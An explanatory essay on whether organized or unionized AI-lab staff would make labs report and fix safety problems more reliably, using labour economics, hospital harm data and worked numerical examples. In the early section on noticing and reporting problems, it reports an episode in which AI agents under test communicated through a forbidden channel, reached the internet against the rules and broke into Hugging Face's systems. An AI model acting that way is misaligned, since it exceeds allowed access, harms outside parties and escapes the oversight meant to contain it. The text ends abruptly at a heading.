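# Would organized employees make AI labs report and fix safety problems more reliably?

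## How safety problems get reported at work, and what organizing means

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their employees train and test the models and run the computer systems that should contain them, so they will often learn of a safety problem before any regulator or journalist does. An employee can raise the problem alone, with a manager or an internal safety team. Employees can also raise it together, as workers in mines, hospitals and airlines have long done through trade unions, which deal with employers on their members' behalf.

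Some people in and around the labs think staff would get safety problems reported and fixed more reliably by acting together than by acting alone. Others think a union would change little, or would do harm. Most of the evidence comes from older industries. Much of the disagreement is about what goes wrong after someone notices a danger and before it is gone.

### Noticing, reporting and fixing

For a safety problem to get fixed, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it to a person who can act, and that person has to fix it. A workplace can be good at one of these steps and bad at the next, so a union might improve reporting without getting more problems fixed.

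One AI safety problem occurred in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

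All three steps failed at some point in this episode. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team first saw an agent using the forbidden channel, and agents reaching the internet against the rules, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the channel existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff who looked into it decided that the evaluation could go on. OpenAI also failed to notice the break-in itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of it about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Neither Axios nor Forlini describes an employee who kept quiet out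 of fear. The people who saw something either did not grasp what it meant or did not get it to the right people, and protection against punishment alone would not have fixed that.

Hospitals give a better idea of how many problems go unreported, because investigators there can start from the harm and check whether it was recorded. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked hospitals what they had done about cases of harm that its own staff had already identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. The hospitals' answers covered 266 events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the events appeared in no reporting or surveillance system, and that the inspectors could not tell for another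 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. In a further 18%, the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones.

That left 94 events that the hospitals had certainly captured. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of them, and found that hospitals had investigated 17 and changed something after 11. If those 48 are typical, only about one harm event in ten overall led to any change. Some of this inaction is defensible, since hospitals explained that they had thought some events unpreventable or had already dealt with an obvious cause. Still, the failure to act on captured events is about as bad as the failure to capture them, and a campaign to make staff report more would not fix it.

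Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the events the hospitals captured, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, so the hospitals caught many events without waiting for a nurse or doctor to speak up. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, looked only at incident reporting systems and estimated that they captured 14% of harm. The newer figure also covers other surveillance, so the two figures don't reliably show a trend.

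Staff surveys can measure what people expect to happen if they speak up, which the inspectors' method cannot. The charity Patient Safety Learning, in its response to the 2025 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, found that 86% of respondents said their organization encouraged them to report errors and incidents, but 41% could not say with confidence that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one. About 71% would feel secure raising a concern about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organization would address it. In addition, 39% did not agree that they heard about changes made after an incident. Patient Safety Learning adds that people who never see their employer act on a concern have less reason to raise the next one. If so, failing to fix problems could eventually reduce reporting too.

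### Why one employee stays silent

Employees can reasonably fear retaliation, which means punishment for raising a concern, ranging from a stalled career to dismissal. The person who reports a problem takes that risk personally, while fixing the problem benefits everyone it endangered.

Suppose, for illustration, that fixing a fault is worth $1,000 to each of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom work for the company, and that reporting it raises the chance of a fix by ten percentage points. The report is then worth $100 to each person and $10 million in total. Suppose also that the employee who reports the fault can expect to lose $50,000 through damage to their career. An employee who considered only their own interests would compare $100 with $50,000 and say nothing, even though the report's total value is 200 times its cost to them.

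Getting safety problems reported is what economists call a public goods problem. *The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) lists safety conditions among the features of a workplace that affect every employee, as fire protection affects every citizen. Each worker is tempted to let a colleague complain and then share the benefit, which is the "free rider" problem. Freeman and Medoff add that workers stay silent because the employer can fire a protester, so "individual protest is dangerous". As they read American labour law in 1979, it protected workers from retaliation only when they acted as a group.

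In the invented example, the 2,000 employees together stand to gain $200,000 from a report that costs one of them $50,000. They would therefore benefit from jointly protecting the person who speaks up, and a union is one way to do that. Now suppose the fault endangers only the 98,000 people outside the company. The report is still worth $9.8 million to the world, but the employees gain nothing from it. However well they organize, they no longer have a self-interested reason to protect their colleague, though they may still do so out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation.

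### Leaving or speaking up

The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organization lets people down, they can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which is voice. A diner with salty soup can go to another restaurant or tell the chef. *Exit and Voice*, a dictionary entry on the theory (Hirschman, 2018), observes that voice often takes more time and effort than an individual could ever get back, even where nobody threatens reprisals, so it tends to depend on people joining together. Hirschman later thought the original case for voice had been "too timid", and a later essay, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, discusses situations in which the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit.

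Hirschman's formal theory concerned customers. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* points out that Freeman and Medoff applied it to employees, and that people argued workers needed a say long before any of these writers. In Freeman and Medoff's version, exit means quitting and voice means discussing with the employer what should change. A union provides *collective voice*. It speaks for the whole workforce, which deals with the free-rider problem of each worker leaving it to others to speak up, and it protects those who do.

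Resigning has drawbacks for an AI employee who is worried about safety. A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, says that employees sometimes resign for ethical reasons but lose all their bargaining power with the company when they do. They also forfeit any unvested stock, meaning shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough. And the company often loses the person who noticed the problem.

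Freeman and Medoff also argue that a company without a union attends mainly to the workers most likely to leave, who tend to be younger and more mobile. A union has elected leaders, so it attends more to what the average member wants. In a factory, this shifts influence towards older workers who cannot easily move, while in a lab it would shift influence towards the typical engineer. If only a small group of researchers cares intensely about safety and they could easily find work elsewhere, their threat to leave might carry more weight than their votes in a union of thousands. If most of the staff share the concern, a union would be more effective.

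Freeman and Medoff accepted that unions also have what they called a monopoly face, the power to push wages above the competitive level for a select group. But they argued that economists had looked only at that face. Part of their support came from Freeman's study of resignations, *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff*, which found that union members quit less often, even after adjusting for the unions' monopoly power. Freeman also conceded that voice is extremely hard to separate from everything else a union does. Fewer resignations are in any case weak evidence about safety. They are consistent with workers having found a way to complain, but they don't show what the workers complain about or whether anybody listens.

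### What counts as organizing

"Organized employees" here means staff who act together on workplace matters, whether or not they have a union that the employer recognizes. Forms of organizing differ greatly in what they can force a company to do.

The strongest form of organizing is a recognized union. An employer recognizes a union when it accepts, voluntarily or under legal order, that the union negotiates for a defined group of staff. Collective bargaining is the negotiation that follows, and it ends in an agreement that covers everyone in the group. For safety reporting, the most important clause in such an agreement is probably *just cause*, which requires the employer to prove a good reason before disciplining or dismissing someone. Most American employees instead work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

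A just cause clause needs a procedure to enforce it. An employee who loses a job after reporting a fault files a formal complaint, called a grievance, usually with the union's help. If the union and the company can't settle it, an arbitrator from outside hears both sides and makes a binding decision. In 1979 Freeman and Medoff found grievance procedures in 99% of major American union contracts and arbitration in 95%, while relatively few companies without unions had anything comparable. In the arithmetic above, this procedure lowers the $50,000 but doesn't directly change the chance that management repairs the fault.

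A union without recognition can still collect dues, advise its members and campaign in public, but the employer has no duty to negotiate with it. Staff who want recognition generally have to start with an unrecognized union, as Google DeepMind's British employees set out to do when they decided in May 2026 to unionize. A staff association is a looser arrangement that speaks for employees in consultations with management and usually has no contract to enforce. Some associations rely on the employer for money and meeting time, which limits how much pressure they can put on it.

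Employees can also act together through an open letter. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) describes an April 2026 letter in which more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. A letter is quick to organize, and signing as a group gives each employee some protection. But once the company has answered or ignored it, there is no lasting organization to check whether a promise was kept or to defend a signatory who loses a promotion a year later.

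Any of these groups, or an employee acting alone, can *escalate* a concern, which means taking it to someone with more power to act, such as a senior manager, the board, a regulator or the public. People often don't escalate concerns even when the law requires it. Of the 94 harm events that American hospitals recorded, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to the authorities, and they reported five, according to Fierce Healthcare.

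### Where the views part

Members of a miners' union have a strong reason to bargain for safer mines because a roof collapse would injure them. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, harmed a company other than OpenAI, and Axios lists further outside victims, including a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. OpenAI's own systems were harmed too, but no employee was in physical danger. One participant in *Unions for AI safety?*, a discussion among people in the effective altruism movement, doubts that unions would improve AI safety for roughly this reason, arguing that workers commonly act on their own safety but much less commonly on matters such as air pollution that do not directly affect their work. One of the main points in dispute is therefore whether unions protect outsiders, such as hospital patients and airline passengers.

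Another question is whether unions increase reporting and reduce harm even for their own members. These two effects can move injury statistics in opposite directions. In American coal mines, unionization has been associated with more recorded injuries but fewer deaths, so injury records alone would make union mines look more dangerous. A further question is whether reported problems get fixed, and the hospital figures give little reason to expect that reporting alone is enough.

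The remaining disagreements between supporters and sceptics are about the labs themselves. One is over what the law allows, particularly whether staff could oblige a company to negotiate over how it tests a model, as opposed to how it pays and disciplines them. The others are over whether lab employees, given their pay and stock, are willing to organize around safety, and whether they have enough leverage to make a company delay a model it wants to release.

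## The case that organized staff would make labs safer

Supporters of organizing usually start from what lab staff know and how hard they are to replace. In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too*, Kate Andrias, who teaches labour law at Columbia, argues that the people who build AI see its risks early and understand the systems better than the executives who deploy them. These workers are also expensive to hire and train. Andrias concludes that they can act collectively to help protect "society's interests more broadly" as well as their own.

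In a November 2026 post, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that top researchers are so scarce that a lab would negotiate with them even if no law required it to. If that is right, gaps in labour law matter much less for them than for most workers.

Sofia Liguori, a physicist, took part in the union drive at Google DeepMind before resigning over its military contracts. She told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that no AI regulation can succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does.

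All of this assumes that staff would use their power to make the company more careful. One participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that managers will accept more risk than the public would want, because a company that releases a powerful model takes a large part of the gains while everyone shares the risk. Workers without stock options share less in the gains, and rapid progress might automate their jobs, so they have more reason to favor caution. But the argument is weakest for the researchers with the most leverage, because many of them hold stock. Another participant, who had talked with employees of major labs, thought these employees worried less about safety than their managers did.

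Supporters have a partial answer to this. If a lab could release a model only when both management and staff agreed, staff couldn't force through a release that management opposed. Even staff who were less cautious than management on average might still object to a particular release, so the number of dangerous releases would not rise and might fall. This works only if staff can block releases but not speed them up. A union that could also press for faster releases, because delay lowers the value of its members' shares, might make a lab less safe.

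### Safety in numbers

The simplest way organizing could help is by changing what an individual employee risks and stands to achieve. The last section's example had an employee who cared only about their own interests. Most people who worry about AI safety also care about strangers, so suppose instead that an employee reports a problem if

*chance the report brings a fix × value the employee places on the fix > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation.*

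Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would personally give up as much as $100,000 to see a safety problem fixed, whether out of conscience or for any other reason. Retaliation would cost them $200,000. If they report the problem alone, they have a 10% chance of getting it fixed and a 25% chance of facing retaliation. If ten employees report it together, the chance of a fix rises to 40% and each person's chance of facing retaliation falls to 6%.

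| Situation | Chance of a fix | Expected value of reporting | Chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Does the employee report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10% | $10,000 | 25% | $50,000 | No |
| Ten together, harder to ignore but no harder to punish | 40% | $40,000 | 25% | $50,000 | No |
| Ten together, harder to punish but no harder to ignore | 10% | $10,000 | 6% | $12,000 | No |
| Ten together, harder to ignore and to punish | 40% | $40,000 | 6% | $12,000 | Yes |

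In this example, both changes are needed. Employees who share the risk still have little reason to speak if management ignores them.

Both changes are plausible. A manager can write off one critic as mistaken or disgruntled, but would find that harder with ten people from several teams. If the company fired all ten at once, it would lose their work and could hardly blame poor performance. Still, acting as a group does not guarantee protection. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Those 50 were a tiny fraction of Google's workforce. Numbers protect a group only if it includes people the company would struggle to lose, or enough people that losing them all would hurt the company.

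The $200,000 figure may also be far too low for a lab. With the other numbers unchanged, the ten would again stay silent if retaliation cost each of them more than about $670,000. A senior researcher's unvested stock could easily be worth more than that. Acting together might therefore protect a junior engineer well but do little for the senior colleague who knows more and whose departure the company fears most.

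### Job protection and legal help

A union contract could lower the cost of retaliation even for someone who reports alone. Under a just cause clause, an arbitrator could order the company to reinstate a dismissed employee with back pay. Suppose this cuts the cost of retaliation from $200,000 to $32,000 and leaves its likelihood at 25%. The expected cost falls to $8,000, which is below the $10,000 that the lone employee expects to gain, so they report without having to persuade any colleagues.

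The clause would do this whether or not the union cared about AI. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, the participant who favours organizing says that even if safety never became a union's priority, job security could make employees "more likely to voice safety concerns". This may be the best argument for an ordinary union, since members who disagree about AI risk only need to want protection against arbitrary dismissal, as workers in most occupations do.

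For the clause to have this effect, the lab would have to recognize a union and agree to the clause. The arbitrator's remedy would have to cover unvested stock, which may be worth much more than the lost salary. The arbitrator would also have to be able to see and reverse the retaliation. An employee who stops getting interesting projects, or loses access to computing power for experiments, may never receive a disciplinary notice to challenge. And the clause might not protect someone who took confidential material to a journalist, because the company could argue that this was a good reason for dismissal.

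Legal help would make such protections easier to use, and some is already available without a union. AIWI, which runs a support site for people inside AI companies, lists defence funds that offer free legal advice and grants towards costs. One of them, the LASST AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, has lawyers who can advise people before they speak up. The funds decide case by case whom to support and how much to pay, so an employee can't be sure of their help. A union could offer members more certainty, but unions also choose which grievances to take to arbitration. The added benefit of a union is therefore mostly the contract.

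A union could also negotiate over contract terms that discourage criticism. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's contract for researchers contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company. The company began looking at amending existing contracts after Liguori, a former employee, publicized the clause. That somewhat weakens the case for a union, since one person's publicity seems to have started the change. But Liguori had already given up the job by then, and a union could seek the same change for people who want to stay.

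### Someone has to go first

The comparison for ten employees starts after all ten have agreed to speak. To get that agreement, one of them has to approach the other nine without knowing who will join, and any of the nine might tell a manager.

In the invented example, the person who goes first gains a net $28,000 if the group forms ($40,000 minus $12,000) and loses a net $40,000 if nobody joins ($10,000 minus $50,000). Going first is therefore worthwhile only if they think the group has at least a 59% chance of forming. Ten people who would gladly speak together could all stay silent because each doubts that the others will join.

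The free-rider problem returns once some colleagues have signed. If nine have already signed and would report anyway, a tenth signature might raise the chance of a fix only from 38% to 40%. That increase is worth $2,000 to the tenth person, but signing has an expected cost of $12,000. If all ten reason this way, nobody files the report, even though each of them wants it filed.

A standing organization could reduce both problems by collecting conditional signatures. Each employee confidentially agrees to sign a report if nine others do, and the organization reveals nothing until it has ten names. The first person to sign risks little, because an attempt that stalls at four signatures stays secret. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, similarly used encryption so that a lawyer would learn of a case only after enough people had named the same person. If exactly ten employees are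 willing to sign, each also knows that the report depends on their own signature, so none is tempted to leave it to the others.

The organization has to be good at keeping secrets. If the names had a 10% chance of leaking after a failed attempt, the first person to sign would face an expected loss of $5,000 if the attempt failed. Signing first would then be worthwhile whenever the group had more than about a 15% chance of forming, compared with 59% without the organization. But every leak that became known would make the next signature harder to get.

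An elected union representative could solve the problem more directly by raising the matter in the union's name, since going first would be part of the job. The just cause clause would also help, because in the example it made even a lone report worth the risk.

Neither arrangement suits every problem. If only three people saw a worrying test result, the company can guess who complained, whatever name is on the report. Collecting signatures also takes time. An employee who sees an AI agent breaking out of a test should call whoever can shut it down, and an organization that encouraged them to wait for nine colleagues would do harm. Conditional signatures make more sense for slower problems, such as a monitoring system that nobody has repaired for months or a promised evaluation the company keeps postponing.

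### Keeping track and putting the pieces together

A concern can disappear along with the person who raised it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company breaks up their team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. After that, no specific person is responsible for checking whether anything changed.

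DeepMind's ethics board is another example. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Lovely writes, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) the company built. The board met in 2015 and never again. Lovely concludes that a promise with nothing to back it up is "marketing".

A staff organization could keep a dated list of concerns and promises, meet management on a fixed schedule, and raise each item again until someone had fixed it or explained why not. If the employee who first noticed a problem resigned, a representative would take it over. This is the mechanism aimed most directly at fixing problems rather than reporting them. With it, the ethics board might have continued to meet, or at least its disappearance might have become public earlier.

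But a staff organization can last for years without anyone listening to it. John Chadfield, the national officer for technology at the Communication Workers Union, said in November 2026 that DeepMind's management had passed the staff's request for recognition to its human resources and labour relations people, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) also includes the company's reply that it had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, and had acted in good faith. Whoever is right, a standing channel needs to reach someone with authority over the model in question. Its representatives also need enough information to judge whether a problem has really been fixed, and permission to take it further if it hasn't.

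A lasting organization could also gather information scattered among employees. In the OpenAI episode, what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders handling a related incident in July. Employees who each know only part of a problem may all reasonably decide that their part isn't worth reporting.

In another invented example, three employees each notice a different oddity in a model. Before seeing anything, each would have put the chance of a serious fault at 5%. Each oddity is four times as likely to appear if the fault is real as if it isn't. An employee who sees one oddity should raise their estimate to about 17%, and one who hears of all three should raise it to about 77%. If staff tell their managers only about faults they think are more likely than not, all three employees will keep quiet unless they tell each other what they saw, in which case all three would want to report.

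The arithmetic depends on the oddities being independent. If all three employees had looked at the same faulty dashboard, hearing from the second and third would add almost nothing. Employees would also have to be free to share technical details with the organization, and labs restrict access to information, partly for sound security reasons. A good incident database run by the company could collect these observations without a union. Staff organization helps here mainly when employees trust their colleagues more than the company's system with a half-formed suspicion.

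### Refusing to do the work

The company could still read the report and do nothing. To change its mind, staff might need to make inaction harmful to the company, and Alexander's argument about scarcity matters most here. Lovely writes that organizers need "to make capitulation cost more than resistance".

Suppose that fixing a problem would delay a model by a month and cost the lab $100 million, and that a walkout by the people who train the model would cost it $500 million. Managers who cared only about money would fix the problem if they thought leaving it unfixed carried a more than 20% chance of a walkout. Staff could therefore get the problem fixed without striking, as long as management believed they might.

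Liguori thinks labs are unusually exposed to this threat because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people working on them continuously. The companies "cannot afford strikes", Liguori told Steinhorn. Current DeepMind employees also told Steinhorn that skilled researchers are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them, and that it has had no layoffs in years. They said the technology moves so fast that newcomers might need longer to train than a model lasts. The employees Steinhorn interviewed all supported the union, so they had reasons to overstate its strength, though a long period without layoffs fits what they say.

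Some of the DeepMind organizers have considered a less visible tactic called "research strikes". According to the Guardian report that Lovely quotes, staff would hold back from work that significantly improves products such as Gemini but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. This would protect individuals, since a manager would struggle to tell a striker from a researcher who was making little progress. But a company can't respond to pressure it hasn't noticed, so the tactic would be a poor bargaining tool unless the organizers announced it. It is also unclear whether the law would protect people who refused work in either way.

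A shortage of skilled staff gives organized employees leverage only if the shortage is real and the people who are hard to replace would join. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, an interview by Blanc (2026), the labour organizer JS Tan says that technology workers had a lot of individual bargaining power until about 2022, because an unhappy employee could take another job. Since then companies have cut staff and targeted AI ethics teams, among others. Tan is describing the technology industry in general, and the best AI researchers are in a much stronger position. But if only a few dozen people at a lab are irreplaceable, the lab can try to satisfy them separately and ignore everyone else.

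Google seems to have done something like this before. DeepMind's founders had enough leverage in 2014 to obtain the ethics board. When they tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, according to the New York Times account that Lovely quotes. Scarcity made Google respond both times, first with a promise it didn't keep and then with money. So even if a lab would negotiate, staff who wanted a safer model would have to refuse higher pay offered in its place, and they'd need a way to enforce whatever they won.

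Lovely strongly supports the DeepMind organizers but sees limits to their leverage. In Lovely's view, AI workers can influence whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but probably can't turn them away from their main goal of automating human work. The workers' leverage would also shrink if AI systems could do AI research without them. In May 2026, Lovely noted talk that this might happen within the year but expected it to take longer. Either way, anyone who wants to use that leverage has a reason to organize soon.

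### Organizing across rival labs

Staff at one lab can win concessions by making a threat and still not make AI safer. If they force a month's delay while competitors carry on, a less careful company may take the lead. Management will make this argument, and many employees will find it persuasive.

An organization with members at several labs might get around this problem with the same approach as the conditional signatures. Staff at each lab would agree to withhold some kind of work only if staff at the others did, so no company would lose ground to the rest. The participant quoted earlier from *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* proposes a body called "Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI", modelled on the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb helped found in 1945. It would recruit across companies and countries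 and wouldn't need a majority at any company. Its members would lack a union's legal protections, but the participant expects that public attention would make companies reluctant to fire them.

Staff of rival labs have shown that they can agree on a text. More than 1,300 of them signed a joint letter in July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the agreement was "striking" given the industry's bitter rivalries. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would let the world pace AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. An employee risks much less by signing such a request than by refusing to train a model, and the employer loses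 almost nothing, so the letter is only weak evidence that staff would stop work together.

For that to happen, the organization would need members at every lab that could take the lead, including labs in China, where the law does not allow independent unions. Enough people at each lab would also have to care about safety. A participant in *Unions for AI safety?* points out that those who care most may move to the company they think is most careful, leaving fewer of them at the others. The same participant worries that labs would stop hiring safety-minded people if they got a reputation for slowing companies down. Some prominent researchers want safety-minded staff to quit the labs altogether, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged in October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Staff who followed that advice could no longer pressure a lab by refusing to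 work.

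## The case that a union would do little or do harm

Organizing makes a lab safer only if the staff want more caution than they are getting and can bear the consequences of pressing for it. Sceptics doubt that either condition holds. Some also think a successful union would do harm, by holding back skilled work or by driving cautious people out of the labs that most need them.

### Employees own part of the company

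Labs pay employees partly in shares and options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. Most of these awards vest in instalments, typically over four years, so someone who leaves halfway through keeps about half.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed how much money employees can have at stake. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards, and that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) values the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Early employees raise that average a lot, but Cameron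 cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million.

A hypothetical employee has 100,000 options at that average price and is halfway through a four-year vesting schedule. At the first day's closing price, each option is worth $94.26, so the employee has $4.7 million in vested options and would lose another $4.7 million in unvested options if dismissed. In the last section's example, ten employees who could report a problem together would have stayed silent if retaliation cost each of them more than about $670,000, which is about a seventh of what this employee would lose.

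The employee also loses money if a safety campaign succeeds. Suppose staff force the company to delay a model by a month. If the only effect is that all future profits arrive a month later, and investors discount future money at 10% a year, the shares lose about 0.8% of their value and the employee loses about $78,000. If a rival takes the lead and the shares fall by 10%, the employee loses about $970,000.

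They might still want the delay, because an AI that escaped human control could kill them too. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Suppose the employee would pay $100,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one percentage point. The $78,000 delay is then worth it if it lowers that chance by about 0.8 points. Someone who puts the danger at 10% would have to believe that the extra month removes about a thirteenth of it, while someone who puts it at 1% would have to believe that the month removes more than three quarters of it, which few people would. Stock therefore gives people who were only mildly worried a good reason to oppose a delay, though it doesn't turn everyone against caution.

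Employees' equity may influence them less once they can sell it. Before its listing, Anthropic planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, but it also considered longer-than-usual lockups (periods after a listing when insiders may not sell), according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. An employee who has sold several million dollars of stock can afford to lose a job, and less of their wealth depends on the share price.

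On LessWrong, one commenter on the post about unionizing safety staff said unvested stock had persuaded them that organizing lab employees wasn't such a valuable idea. Another replied that union contracts already address most of this problem. Staff could bargain for protection of their unvested stock, guaranteed severance pay, more cash and less stock, and vesting that continues during a strike. A union could also save money in a strike fund to support members while they aren't working.

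These answers address the fear of dismissal better than the wish for a high share price. More cash pay would weaken that wish, but the commenter also suggested profit sharing, which would strengthen it. A strike fund could replace salaries but could hardly replace stock. The hypothetical employee's options vest at about $196,000 a month, so compensating 1,000 such strikers would cost nearly $200 million a month. Continued vesting during a strike would solve that, but the company would have to agree to keep rewarding people who were striking against it. Staff would also have to win the contract before its protections applied to them.

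### Visas

Many AI researchers in the United States are there on work visas. Someone who loses a job on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different immigration status or leave the country. Striking is risky for these researchers because American employers may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Employers must then put the strikers on a list for rehiring, but that is little help to someone whose right to stay depends on the job.

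A well-known researcher could probably get an offer from a rival lab within the 60 days, but a junior engineer might not. Visas therefore deter some of the people with the least stock to lose, so a union could have trouble recruiting at both ends of the pay scale.

The commenter who listed contract terms included immigration clauses and longer notice of dismissal, which would give visa holders more time. The post suggested that charities could offer jobs and sponsorship to people who resigned over safety. But the jobs would have to be genuine, and a charity that promised them might suddenly have to employ dozens of expensive researchers.

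The post's author had questioned whether a union was realistic, citing stock, visas, and limits in American law on what a union may bargain over and who may join. In October 2026 the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig disagreed at length with most of this pessimism, and the author added a note saying that Bruenig had moved them towards thinking a union possible. His response answers the claim that staff couldn't form a union, but leaves open what they would do with one.

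### What most members would vote for

Under majority voting, the position of the member in the middle tends to win, however strongly a minority feels, which is known as the median-member problem. Suppose a union's 1,000 members vote on how many extra weeks of safety testing to demand before a release. A hundred want twelve weeks, 350 want four and 550 want none. The average is 2.6 weeks, but the union demands none because most members want none.

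Most evidence about lab staff's views consists of impressions and signatures. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That fits the impression of the forum participant, mentioned in the last section, who found lab employees less worried than their managers.

The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development is also poor evidence that reckless managers are holding back a cautious workforce. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These low percentages don't show that ordinary staff are indifferent, because Zvi also notes that the effort to collect signatures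 seems to have concentrated on senior people, so many of the others may never have been asked to sign.

Members may also be worried about something other than safety problems. Steinhorn reports that the union drive at DeepMind's London office grew mainly out of anger at the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. A DeepMind researcher told Lovely in late 2023 that people there didn't discuss long-term risk in the office. One of the London employees believes that Americans in the industry care more about the risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts. The same employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff are interested in organizing, partly over governance changes that would concentrate power. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together, demanding the return of the chief executive the board had fired.

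In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant linked to historical evidence that workers and unions do not always care more about safety than management does. Some factory workers actively resisted safety measures, according to Jason Crawford's blog The Roots of Progress, during a period when the death rate in American iron and steel fell from about 220 per 100,000 full-time workers in 1907 to 26.3 in 2019. McIvor (2021), in *Guardians of workers’ bodies*, summarizes historians who think unions put wages, job security and compensation ahead of prevention. Many nineteenth-century craft and mining unions provided insurance for injured members, but these historians think they could have done far more to prevent the injuries. One of them, Paul Weindling, wrote that unions "have often made pay a priority, and neglected health issues".

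Other historical evidence is more favorable to unions. According to a post on the science blog of NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, safety laws were often popular with workers, who preferred preventing accidents to dealing with the consequences, and unions regularly argued for such laws. Both accounts can be true, since a union can campaign for a safety law and still trade safety for pay in negotiations. The critical historians' account is worrying for AI because the injured workers were the unions' own members, and a union that neglected its members' lungs would probably do less to protect people outside it.

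A union's political influence could also do harm. One participant in *Unions for AI safety?* argues that a union slightly more cautious than management could still make things worse if it were less cautious than lawmakers, because unions lobby. Others compare a possible AI union to police, dockworker and fossil fuel unions, whose interests can differ sharply from the public's. American unions in general have not led the opposition to AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) finds in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many see reasons to support the industry, even though its leaders predict mass job losses.

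In the *Unions for AI safety?* discussion, the original poster replied that people who join a union are likely to care more about safety than those who don't, and that they knew of no union that had prioritized going faster. The American construction unions that campaigned for the Keystone XL oil pipeline come close. The point about membership is stronger, but it applies more to a small voluntary group than to a recognized union, which has to bargain for everyone in its unit. The voluntary group would be more cautious but have less power.

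Supporters can also point out that the demands of a union worried about weapons may be useful for other purposes. Lovely reports that the DeepMind organizers want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. An engineer could use that right to refuse to help release a poorly tested model, even if the colleagues who won it were motivated by Gaza. This is the most convincing reply to the median-member problem, because a majority would only have to want the right to refuse, not share the engineer's fears.

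### Cautious staff could leave, or never get hired

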